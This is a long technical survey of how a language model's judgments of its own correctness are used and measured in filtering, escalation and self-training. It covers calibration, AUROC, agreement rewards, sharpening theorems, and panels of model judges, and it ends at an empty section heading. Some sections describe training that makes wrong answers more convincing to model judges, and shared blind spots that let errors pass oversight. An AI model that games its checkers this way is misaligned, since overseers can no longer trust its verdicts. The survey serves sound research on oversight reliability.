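# Relying on a language model's own judgment of correctness in oversight and training

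## What a model's judgment of its own correctness is, and how it is used

A language model's wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones. Someone who has to tell them apart without an answer key can show the model the question and its own answer, and ask whether the answer is correct. The reply is one kind of correctness judgment, which is any signal from a model about whether its own answer is right. Software can act on that signal without human review.

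In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested a simple version of this. The program gives the model a multiple-choice question and takes the option the model considers most probable. It then shows the same model the question and that answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and measures how much probability the model puts on "True" relative to "False". The program returns the answer if this figure is high and abstains otherwise. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, got 39.8% of the questions wrong on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Among the half of its answers that it rated most likely to be correct, only 12.1% were wrong. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, the same procedure reduced the error rate only from 47.1% to 35.1%. These results show that the check can help much more on some kinds of question than on others,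 but Phalod warns that the two question sets differ in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate a cause.

### The forms a judgment takes

The most basic signal is the answer probability. A language model works in tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying these along an answer gives the probability of the whole,

$$P(\text{answer}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T.$$

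Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and each factor is the probability of one token, given the question and the tokens already written. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so three tokens at 0.8 each give 0.51, and ten give 0.11. Many researchers therefore take the $T$-th root, which gives 0.8 in both cases. In Phalod's tests of Qwen2.5-7B, however, the plain product separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the root did. On TruthfulQA it also did better than the True/False question, which needs a second pass through the model.

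Stated confidence is a number that the model writes in its reply. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show the model its full response and ask for a score from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). This method doesn't require access to the model's internal probabilities, which ordinary users never see. But the score can be nearly uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

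To measure agreement between samples, a program asks the model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the generation, and counts how many answers match. Yang and colleagues draw ten responses and take the share that match the first. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, draws fifty and takes the share that give the most common answer. This measures how consistent the answers are, and a model can be consistently wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of Ding's entries for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Its majority answer was wrong about 52% of the time overall, so selecting high-agreement answers barely reduced the error rate. Selection helped more with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini when it was instructed to reason step by step. Its answers were wrong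 42% of the time overall and 28% of the time at high agreement. (Students on a graduate course collected these samples with their own prompts. Ding reran the comparison of the two models on 48 questions with one fixed prompt, and GPT-4.1 was again more consistent but not more accurate.) *MILES* (2026), which uses agreement to select material for a model's memory, also found that GPT-4.1-mini's high-agreement answers were more accurate than its answers as a whole on every benchmark tested.

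In a written critique, the model goes through an answer and explains what may be wrong with it. A person can follow up on specific objections in a critique, which a bare score such as 73% doesn't provide. Programs usually need a result they can count, so pipelines tend to require a verdict or a score at the end. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) have the checking model write out its reasoning and then put "correct" or "incorrect" in a box. Phalod's True/False figure is a verdict expressed as a probability, a method that Kadavath and colleagues (2022) studied under the name P(True).

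These signals can conflict for the same answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model's token probabilities can be trustworthy while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. A claim that a model "knows when it is wrong" therefore means little without specifying which signal was measured.

### What developers do with it

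A model that checks answers, including its own, is usually called a judge. In filtering, the program drops the answers that the judge marks as wrong, or keeps drawing new answers until one passes, which is called rejection sampling. Lu and colleagues note that if the program can keep drawing for as long as it needs, the share of returned answers that are right approaches the judge's precision, meaning the share of accepted answers that are right. A filtering mistake causes harm when the wrong answer reaches whoever asked for it.

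When a model's judgment is used in training, its mistakes affect what the model learns. In the simplest version, the developer keeps the answers that the model marks as good and trains on them. Other versions use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high score. A confidence reward rises with the probability or certainty that the model gives its own output. An agreement reward goes to samples that match the most common answer among the model's own samples. A self-rewarding loop uses the model's judgments to supply the reward or choose the data round after round. The clearest example is the work on self-rewarding language models, in which one model both writes and marks the answers. Anthropic's Constitutional AI also replaced some human labels with a model's feedback. Such training can cause sharpening, which concentrates the model's probability on answers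 it already favours. Whether that helps depends on whether those answers are right.

Escalation sends an output to a person or a stronger system when the model judges that it may be wrong. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diagnostic network that passes a case to doctors when its confidence is low. The main risk is confident errors, because nobody reviews them.

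Relying on a model's own judgment is attractive mostly because it saves human labour. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) reports that researchers turned to training models on their own output because annotating reasoning steps by hand is costly. In deployment, too few people are available to read the outputs. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that software agents increasingly act on model outputs without supervision, so for many outputs the realistic alternative to the model's own judgment is no check at all.

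### Measuring whether the judgment is any good

Calibration is the match between confidence and frequency. Of 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), for which one sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

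Here $n$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ the share of the bin's answers that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}$ their average confidence. The ECE is 0 when average confidence equals accuracy in every bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 20 (50%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13.

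A model that says 70% every time, and is right 70% of the time, has an ECE of zero, but a filter can't use its judgment because every answer gets the same score. A filter needs discrimination, which is how well the judgment separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its numerical level. The common measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Calibration and discrimination can move in opposite directions. On ARC-Challenge, the True/False question gave Qwen2.5-7B an AUROC of 0.886, against 0.555 for its length-corrected answer probability, but the ECE worsened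 from 0.166 to 0.239. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC of the True/False question was 0.667.

Yang and colleagues show that ECE has another awkward property. It can change with a model's accuracy even when the model's confidence stays the same. If a model gives every answer the same confidence $q$, and its accuracy $a$ is no higher than $q$, its ECE is $q - a$. At a constant 90% confidence, a model has an ECE of 0.10 on questions where it gets 80% right and 0.60 on questions where it gets 30% right.

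### The same judge on a harder task

Filters have a similar arithmetic problem. Two rates describe a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts: the share of right answers it accepts, and the share of wrong answers it accepts, called the false-accept rate. Both are needed because a judge that accepts every answer would have a perfect score on the first. For example, a judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones might be given 1,000 answers from an easier task and then 1,000 from a harder one.

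| | Easier task: 800 right, 200 wrong | Harder task: 300 right, 700 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (95%) | 760 | 285 |
| Wrong answers accepted (40%) | 80 | 280 |
| All accepted | 840 | 565 |
| Wrong share of the accepted answers | 9.5% | 49.6% |

The judge accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones in both columns, yet about half of the answers it accepts in the second column are wrong. At these rates, acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, on any task. This raises odds of 4 to 1 to 9.5 to 1, and odds of 3 to 7 to roughly even. To bring the share of accepted answers that are wrong on the harder task back down to 9.5%, the false-accept rate would have to drop from 40% to a little over 4%.

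Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as precision minus the accuracy of the unfiltered answers, which is a sensible measure of whether a filter is worth running. In the example, the gain is about 10 percentage points on the easier task and 20 on the harder one, even though the accepted answers are less accurate on the harder task. A developer who tracks only the gain could easily miss that the accepted answers are no longer fit to use.

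In practice the judge rarely stays fixed either. A distribution shift is a difference between the tasks used to train or test a judgment and the tasks on which it is used. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a small example. Before any special training, confidence averaged over agreeing samples had an ECE of 17.6 points on familiar kinds of question and 30.5 points on unfamiliar ones. Lower accuracy alone may explain some of that rise, by the $q - a$ arithmetic above.

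A 40% false-accept rate can also have two different causes. If the judge's mistakes are random, asking it twice and requiring both answers to be acceptances cuts the rate to 16%, and the 80 bad answers accepted on the easier task fall to 32. If the mistakes come from a shared blind spot, a kind of error that both the producer of an answer and its checker fail to recognise, the second judgment repeats the first and all 80 are still accepted. For example, a model whose training text repeats a false date for a battle may give that date and then approve it when asked. Using another company's model as the judge may not solve this problem. In an exploratory comparison, Ding found that GPT-4.1 models and the two smaller of three Claude models picked the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

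An external check is a test of correctness that does not depend on the model's opinion, such as a known answer, a program run, or a proof checker. It can also be wrong, often because it is too strict. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a probability problem whose answer is 448/15625. The model answered 0.028672, which is the same number, but the exact-match rule rejected it. When a model writes the check, the result again depends partly on a model's judgment. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. The programs rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones.

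Every measurement in this list needs an external check, because ECE, AUROC and the false-accept rate are all computed from whether each answer was right. Developers therefore can't measure the quality of a model's judgment on questions nobody has the answers to, which is where they most want to use it.

### Pseudo-labels and confirmation bias

Researchers in image recognition encountered much of this before anyone tried it with chatbots. In pseudo-labelling, they train a classifier on a small set of labelled images, run it on a large unlabelled set, and then train it further using its own predictions as labels. Often they use only the predictions above some confidence threshold. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) describes how training on an incorrect prediction raises the network's confidence in the mistake and makes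 it resist correction. Researchers call this confirmation bias.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, plain pseudo-labelling with 4,000 true labels had an error rate of 11.4%. Arazo and colleagues reduced it to 7.2% with mixup, which lowers the network's confidence by training it on blends of two images and of their labels. With only 500 true labels, the error rate with mixup alone was still 32.1%. A training batch of 100 images then contained about one truly labelled image, so they also put a minimum number of truly labelled images in every batch.

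The same loop occurs in language models, largely unchanged. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it for rewards based on agreement among samples. When the most popular answer is wrong, the samples that give it are rewarded and the correct samples are not, so the wrong answer gains votes in the next round. Wrong labels do not always have this effect. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) measured the training updates in five models and found that majority-vote labels pushed a model in almost the same direction as true labels did, because errors on different questions mostly cancelled out. Training on true labels still gave better results. By this explanation, the number of wrong labels matters less than whether the errors all push the model in the same direction.

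## Mathematical results on learning from one's own judgments

Under an agreement reward, every sample that gives the model's most common answer scores 1 and every other sample scores 0. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what this does to the probability of the favoured answer. Training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

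Here $y$ is a whole response to one question, including the reasoning, and $r(y)$ is its reward. The second term penalizes the trained model for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is, so a small $\beta$ allows large changes.

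Written out, the objective is a sum over responses of $\pi(y)\,[\,r(y) - \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))\,]$. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the total, so the expression in square brackets must have the same value for every response. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With rewards of 1 and 0, the optimum multiplies the probability of each response that ends in the most common answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the others as they were, and rescales everything. If $p$ is the total probability of the responses that end in the most common answer, its new value is

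$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

Each round multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and a model gives one answer 40% of the time, a second 35%, and various others the remaining 25%.

| | Most common answer | Runner-up | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After 1 round | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| After 2 rounds | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
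| After 3 rounds | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The formula does not depend on which answer is correct. Three rounds raise accuracy on this question from 40% to 93% if the most common answer is right, but lower it from 35% to 4% if the runner-up is right.

The table also depends on using the current model as the reference in each round, as He and colleagues do. The penalty then limits only the size of each step. If the reference stayed fixed at the starting model, $p$ would stop at 0.64 however long training continued, because 0.64 is already the optimum for that reference.

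### Does the probability really go to 1?

He and colleagues state a theorem with two assumptions: the most common answer stays the same throughout, and $p$ rises at every step. They conclude that $p$ converges to 1, with the remaining gap shrinking geometrically at rate $e^{-1/\beta}$. These assumptions don't guarantee convergence to 1, because the sequence 0.40, 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875, ... rises at every step but never passes 0.5.

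The proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger assumption, which does work. One training step normally covers only part of the distance from $p$ to the optimum $p'$, and the proof requires that it always cover at least some fixed fraction. If a step covers a fraction $\eta$, it multiplies the gap $1-p$ by

$$1 - \eta\,\frac{(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,p}{1+(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,p}.$$

Since $p$ starts above zero and only rises, this factor stays below 1 by at least a fixed amount, and the gap goes to zero. But the stated rate holds only if every step reaches the optimum ($\eta = 1$), and then only in the limit. In the worked example, successive steps multiply the gap by 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41, and the factor then approaches $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. If each step covers a tenth of the distance to the optimum, the limiting factor is 0.94. Cutting the gap tenfold then takes about 35 steps, compared with two or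 three full steps.

The assumption of a stable majority is reasonable when the program draws many samples. He and colleagues checked it with 1,024 samples on each of four maths problems, and the most common answer never changed. They also consider eight samples, the number in their ordinary training, reasonably stable, but that seems optimistic when two answers have similar probabilities. With the starting probabilities in the table, and if the other answers all differ from one another, the 35% answer appears more often than the 40% answer in about 36% of batches of eight. When two answers are this close, luck in the early rounds therefore partly determines which one wins.

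The theorem also describes training on one question in isolation. In a real network, an update on one question changes the answers to others, which could explain why wrong majority labels largely cancelled out in the measurements reported in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*.

### Why sharpening can improve a model

Training a model on its own output can't add information that the model lacks. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that it can still help because a model can assign a high probability to a good response and still fail to produce it.

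A model can be better at scoring responses than at finding the most probable one. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response is computationally intractable in the worst case. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, can miss it. Suppose a response has two tokens, and the first is A with probability 0.55 or B with probability 0.45. After A, two continuations are equally likely, and after B only one is possible. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a response of probability 0.275, although the response through B has probability 0.45. Huang and colleagues treat sharpening as a way to do the search for the most probable response once, during training, and store the result in the model. They prove that once a response has more than half the probability, greedy decoding finds it.

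Their simplest algorithm draws $N$ responses to each question, keeps the one to which the model gives the highest probability, and trains on those. It works if the model produces its own top response often enough, which they measure with a coverage coefficient,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the model's most probable response to question $x$. This is the average number of draws needed to see the top response once. The total number of samples needed grows in proportion to $C$. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that samples and scores a fixed number of responses per question can avoid this dependence.

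The coverage condition is hard to meet for long answers. If the tokens of a 500-token response have a typical probability of 0.98 each, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00004, and the program needs about 24,000 draws to produce it once. A relaxed version of the theory accepts responses nearly as probable as the best one, which makes the condition considerably easier to meet.

Huang and colleagues also analyse reinforcement learning with the log-probability of a response as a confidence reward. With this reward, the closed-form optimum has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1+1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ this means squaring each probability and rescaling, so three responses at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 move to 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18. The runner-up gains slightly too, which is why their guarantee for this method requires the top response to be more probable than every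 other response by some fixed ratio, called a margin.

Confidence and agreement rewards can favour different answers. Suppose a model reaches one answer through a single derivation with probability 0.10, and another through fifty derivations with probability 0.01 each. A confidence reward favours the first answer because its derivation is the most probable single response, but an agreement reward favours the second because the model reaches it 50% of the time, compared with 10% for the first.

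These theorems explain how training can move a model to its own top response, but they don't establish that this response is right. Huang and colleagues state that nothing guarantees this in advance, and they rely on experiments to support it. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding. The theory therefore requires that the initial model's most probable responses tend to be the good ones, and that the model produces them often enough for the program to find them.

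### When a model's verdicts raise its accuracy

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, bring correctness into the equations. They suppose that a judge gives each response a weight $w$, and that the developer makes each response more or less likely in proportion to its weight. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy after this reweighting minus the accuracy before it. Let $u$ be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. For a single question the gap is

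$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[wu]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} - \mathbb{E}[u] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}.$$

Reweighting therefore helps on a question exactly when the weights correlate positively with correctness among the model's responses to that question. If this correlation is positive on every question, the overall gap is positive.

For a judge that only accepts or rejects, this is the verifier gain from the filtering example, and the formula becomes

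$$\text{gap} = \frac{A(1-A)(T-F)}{AT + (1-A)F},$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the unfiltered responses, $T$ the share of right responses that the judge accepts, and $F$ its false-accept rate. The judge doesn't have to be calibrated, or even very good. It only has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. If the model always gives the same answer to a question, $A$ is 0 or 1 and no judge can help, because there is nothing to choose between.

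An agreement reward corresponds to a weight of $e^{1/\beta}$ on the most common answer and 1 on every other answer. The gap on a question is then positive if the most common answer is right, and negative if another answer that the model sometimes gives is right. In the table above, the first round lowers accuracy by 14 percentage points when the second most common answer is right.

The phrase "on that question" matters because researchers usually compute AUROC over many questions pooled together. Suppose a model gets an easy question right 90% of the time and a hard one right 10% of the time. The judge can distinguish the hard question from the easy one but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within each question, so it accepts 90% of all answers to the easy question and 10% of all answers to the hard one. Pooled over the two, it accepts 82% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones.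 Discarding the answers it rejects, which may leave some questions unanswered, raises accuracy from 50% to 82%. But if the judge is used to choose among answers to the same question, accuracy stays at 90% on the easy question and 10% on the hard one. Good discrimination in a pooled test is therefore weak evidence that training on a judge's verdicts can improve a model's answers.

To turn the gap into a statement about training, Song and colleagues subtract the loss from imperfect copying:

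$$\text{improvement} \ge \text{gap} - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ bounds the difference in accuracy between the reweighted responses and the model trained to imitate them.

They measured the gap on maths problems with models of that period. For the smallest models, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every way of asking for a verdict, even though those models solved some of the problems. With some ways of asking, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew with the amount of computation used to train the model. When they repeated the procedure, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds.

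### Guarantees for repeated self-rewarding

Huang and colleagues' theorems cover a single round of training. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a self-rewarding loop, in which the model from each round supplies the log-probability reward for the next. They first show that one round can fail. In the worst case, the new model gives its own top response a probability of at most one half on a share of questions that is at least of order $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$, ignoring a factor for the size of the model class. Here $\kappa_0$ is the starting model's coverage coefficient, and $n$ is the number of training examples per round, each containing two responses to a question.

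Their main theorem says that repetition removes this dependence on the starting model. After $T$ rounds, the share of questions on which the final model gives its top response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}\left(c^{-1/2} + \kappa_0^{1/2}\,q^{T-1}\right), \qquad q = (1+\sqrt{nc})^{-1/2}.$$

The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the loop gives to its top response on any question. The constant $\gamma$ is the smallest margin, in log-probability, between a top response and the next most likely one. Since $q$ is below 1, the second term in the brackets, which contains $\kappa_0$, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that self-rewarding "robustly overcomes poor initialization".

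The bound supports that conclusion much less than it seems to. The definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so that model gives every top response a probability of at least $c$, and $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. The term that disappears with more rounds is therefore never larger than the permanent term. With $c = 0.01$, $\kappa_0 = 50$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the brackets contain 10 + 7.1 after one round and 10 + 0.6 after three. However many rounds the developer runs, the bound can fall by at most half, apart from the logarithmic factors it omits. A starting model with very low confidence makes $c$ tiny and the permanent term large. More rounds may still help such models in practice, but this theorem doesn't show that they do.

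Success here also means that the final model assigns its top response a probability close to 1, whether or not that response is right. Fu and colleagues describe the early rounds as building internal consistency rather than fitting an outside standard. To conclude that the model is accurate, a developer must still assume that its top responses are good, as Huang and colleagues do, and that confidence and margin conditions hold in every round.

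### The gap between accepted and correct answers

When a developer trains a model on a judge's verdicts, the share of accepted answers is the number that is easy to watch. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, relates this number to accuracy. Let $A$ be the accuracy, $F$ the false-accept rate, and $R$ the false-reject rate, which is the share of right answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts $A(1-R)$ of all answers correctly and $(1-A)F$ wrongly. Adding these and subtracting $A$ gives

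$$\text{accepted share} - \text{accuracy} = (1-A)F - AR \le 1-A.$$

In the filtering example, the judge's accepted share exceeds accuracy by 4 percentage points on the easier task (0.2 × 0.40 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04) and by 26.5 points on the harder one.

A judge can have a gap of zero and still make mistakes, because the two kinds of error can cancel. If 80% of answers are right, a judge that accepts 20% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the right ones accepts 80% of all answers, and one in twenty of those it accepts is wrong.

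No experiment could violate the upper bound, although Zhou calls it falsifiable, because it only reflects the fact that a judge can't accept more than 100% of the answers. The bound is useful for showing how far the accepted share $F$ can exceed the accuracy $A$. The limit is 80 percentage points for a model that is right 20% of the time and 10 points for one that is right 90% of the time. If training makes wrong answers more convincing without making more answers right, $F$ rises while $A$ stays the same, and the gap moves towards this limit. In Zhou's training runs on school maths problems, the gap came close to it.

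### What changes when the judge answers first

Nothing in the identity keeps $F$ below 1. Zhou derives a tighter limit for commit-first judging, in which the judge settles on its own answer before it uses the candidate answer. Suppose the judge's answer doesn't depend on the candidate at all, and the judge accepts only if the two match exactly. To accept a wrong candidate, the judge must have arrived at the same wrong answer itself, so it must have been wrong. Hence

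$$F \le 1 - s,$$

where $s$ is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the candidate got wrong.

The bound depends on the judge's accuracy on the questions that the producer got wrong. A judge might solve 93% of all questions, but if it solves only 40% of the ones that the producer got wrong, the bound is 60% rather than 7%. False acceptances are more likely when the judge and producer share a misconception. If a model gives the same false date for a battle nine times out of ten, a second copy that answers the question before seeing the candidate will accept that date nine times out of ten. If the judge's mistakes instead vary from one attempt to the next, its answers rarely match a wrong candidate, and $F$ can be far below the bound.

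Commit-first judging also has drawbacks. The judge rejects a right answer whenever its own answer is wrong, so a weak judge rejects many of a strong model's correct answers. The method also gives up the advantage that checking an answer can be easier than finding one, which is the basis of Huang and colleagues' theory.

The bound can also be used to test whether a candidate influenced a judge's verdicts. It must have done so if the judge was told to solve the problem before comparing answers but has a false-accept rate above $1-s$. Zhou uses the excess, $\Delta$, to calculate the minimum amount of information that passed from the candidate into the judge's supposedly independent answer, which is $2\Delta^2$ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This minimum exists because a candidate can raise the chance of a match only by changing the distribution of the judge's answers, and Pinsker's inequality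 limits how much that distribution can change for a given amount of information. One of Zhou's judges had a false-accept rate of 0.719 against a limit of 0.07, which implies at least 1.2 bits. That figure assumes the judge solved the problem as instructed, but it may have skipped that step.

### Panels of judges with the same weakness

A panel of judges can repeat a mistake, just as a single judge can when asked twice. Suppose three judges each accept 20% of wrong answers, and an answer passes only if all three accept it. Then 0.8% of wrong answers pass if the judges' mistakes are independent, and 20% pass if they all accept the same wrong answers.

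Between these extremes, Zhou supposes that every wrong answer has some degree of plausibility $s$, and that judge $i$ accepts it with probability $q_i(s)$, which never falls as $s$ rises. Given $s$, the judges decide independently. Now take two wrong answers at random, with plausibilities $s$ and $s'$. Whichever is more plausible, both judges accept it at least as readily, so

$$\bigl(q_1(s)-q_1(s')\bigr)\bigl(q_2(s)-q_2(s')\bigr) \ge 0.$$

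Averaging over all such pairs gives $\mathbb{E}[q_1 q_2] \ge \mathbb{E}[q_1]\,\mathbb{E}[q_2]$. The product $q_1q_2$ also never decreases as plausibility rises, so the same step extends the result to any number of judges. A panel that must be unanimous therefore accepts at least as many wrong answers as independent judges with the same individual rates would.

Even a small share of convincing wrong answers can make three judges much more likely to all accept a wrong answer than if their errors were independent. Suppose each judge accepts the most plausible tenth of wrong answers 90% of the time and the rest about 12% of the time. Each judge's overall false-accept rate is still about 20%, but all three accept 7.5% of wrong answers, more than nine times the 0.8% expected under independence. Nearly all the wrong answers that all three accept come from the plausible tenth.

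Other voting rules don't solve the problem. Zhou considers every rule under which an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection, including majority and weighted votes. When plausibility is high enough that every judge accepts almost every time, the panel does too under any of these rules. Training that makes wrong answers more plausible can therefore never lower the panel's false-accept rate.

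Zhou's conclusion that combining judges can't restore reliability goes further than the proof. A panel that must agree unanimously to accept an answer never accepts more wrong answers than its strictest member, and in the example it reduces the rate from 20% to 7.5%. The proof shows only that a panel can't catch errors that convince every judge. It also assumes that all the verdicts depend on a single scale of plausibility. A judge that runs the code or looks up the date doesn't fit that assumption, so adding one can help even when adding another judge that only reads the text would not.

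### Why each further check is worth less

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, applies the same idea to a program that returns an answer only if it passes $k$ checks in a row. These can be repeated verdicts from one judge or verdicts from several similar ones. Han gives each wrong answer its own false-accept rate $a$, which is high for a convincing mistake and low for an obvious one. A wrong answer passes all $k$ checks with probability $a^k$. Averaged over the model's wrong answers, the share that pass is $m_k = \mathbb{E}[a^k]$. If the judge never rejects a right answer and a share $p_0$ of answers were right to begin with, the share of returned answers that are right is

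$$r_k = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + (1-p_0)\,m_k}.$$

If all wrong answers were equally convincing, $m_k$ would be $\bar a^k$, where $\bar a$ is the average false-accept rate, and errors would decrease exponentially. This is the independence assumption behind an earlier 2026 result by Aksu, the "Odds Law", which Han sets out to correct. When $a$ varies across wrong answers, the first check removes mostly obvious mistakes, leaving mostly convincing ones for later checks. In Han's main example, the average false-accept rate is 30%, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. The first check accepts 30% of wrong answers, the second accepts 51% of those left, and the third accepts 62% of those still left.

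The table gives the percentage of returned answers that are right when half were right at the start. In the last column, the judge also rejects 33% of right answers on average.

| Checks passed | Independent checks | Correlated checks | Correlated checks, with false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 69.0 |
| 2 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 75.1 |
| 3 | 97.4 | 91.3 | 77.6 |
| 5 | 99.8 | 95.3 | 78.7 |
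| 10 | 99.9994 | 98.2 | 75.1 |

A developer who measured one check and assumed independence would expect about 0.2% errors after five checks but would get 4.7%. In the third column, the error rate eventually shrinks only as a power of $k$. The speed of this decrease depends on how many wrong answers the judge almost always accepts.

If the judge always accepts a share $B$ of the wrong answers, then $m_k$ can't fall below $B$, and any number of checks can multiply the odds that an answer is right by at most $1/B$. For example, if half the answers are right at the start and the judge always accepts a tenth of the wrong ones, no number of checks can make more than 91% of the returned answers right.

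Extra checks can even lower reliability, as the last column shows. It starts to fall after five checks and is down to 62.3% by twenty. In this example, the judge has some chance of rejecting nearly any right answer, but it almost always accepts certain wrong ones, so the right answers drop out faster over many checks. Drawing a new candidate after each rejection does not solve this problem, although Han suggests that false rejections then only take up time. The same odds apply to every new candidate, so the program still returns too many of the wrong answers that pass easily.

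To find out how correlated the checks are, a developer needs a set of the model's own answers that are known to be wrong, and two verdicts on each. The correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{m_2 - m_1^2}{m_1(1-m_1)}.$$

If the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers on each check and 15.3% on both, the correlation $\rho$ between the checks is 0.30. Independent checks would have accepted 9% on both. Another model's errors can't be used to estimate $\rho$, because they may not fall in the same blind spots.

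Han has tested these estimates only on simulated data, where the ceiling was much harder to estimate than the correlation. With five verdicts per answer, a judge that always accepted a tenth of the wrong answers looked almost the same as one that accepted those same answers 97% of the time, although the ceiling is 91% for the first and 100% for the second. The difference became clear at fifty verdicts per answer.

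## Measurements of calibration on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The formulas above take a judge's error rates as given, but a developer measures those rates on one set of questions and then uses the judge on others. Kadavath and colleagues examined how well this works in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters that are long out of date.

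"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested two signals. The first, P(True), is the True/False check that Phalod later used. It became more informative when the prompt also listed other answers the model had sampled for the same question. The larger models were well calibrated on many kinds of multiple-choice and true/false questions, as long as the questions were in a suitable format.

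The second signal, P(IK), short for "I know", predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly, before it writes an answer. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers to each training question and trained an extra output of the network to predict the share that were right. The forecasts were good on the kind of question used in training but transferred only partly to new tasks. P(IK) still tended to be higher on questions that the model could answer, but it no longer matched how often the model was right. It also rose when the prompt included a relevant document or a hint, so it did not depend only on how hard the question looked.

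Most models now go through chat training, which can distort their answer probabilities, and many reason at length before answering. Developers often ask models to state their confidence as a percentage rather than rely on those probabilities, and since 2025 several groups have used reinforcement learning to make that percentage more accurate. The 2022 study left open whether a model trained this way learns to recognise its mistakes or learns something easier that usually accompanies correct answers.

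### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

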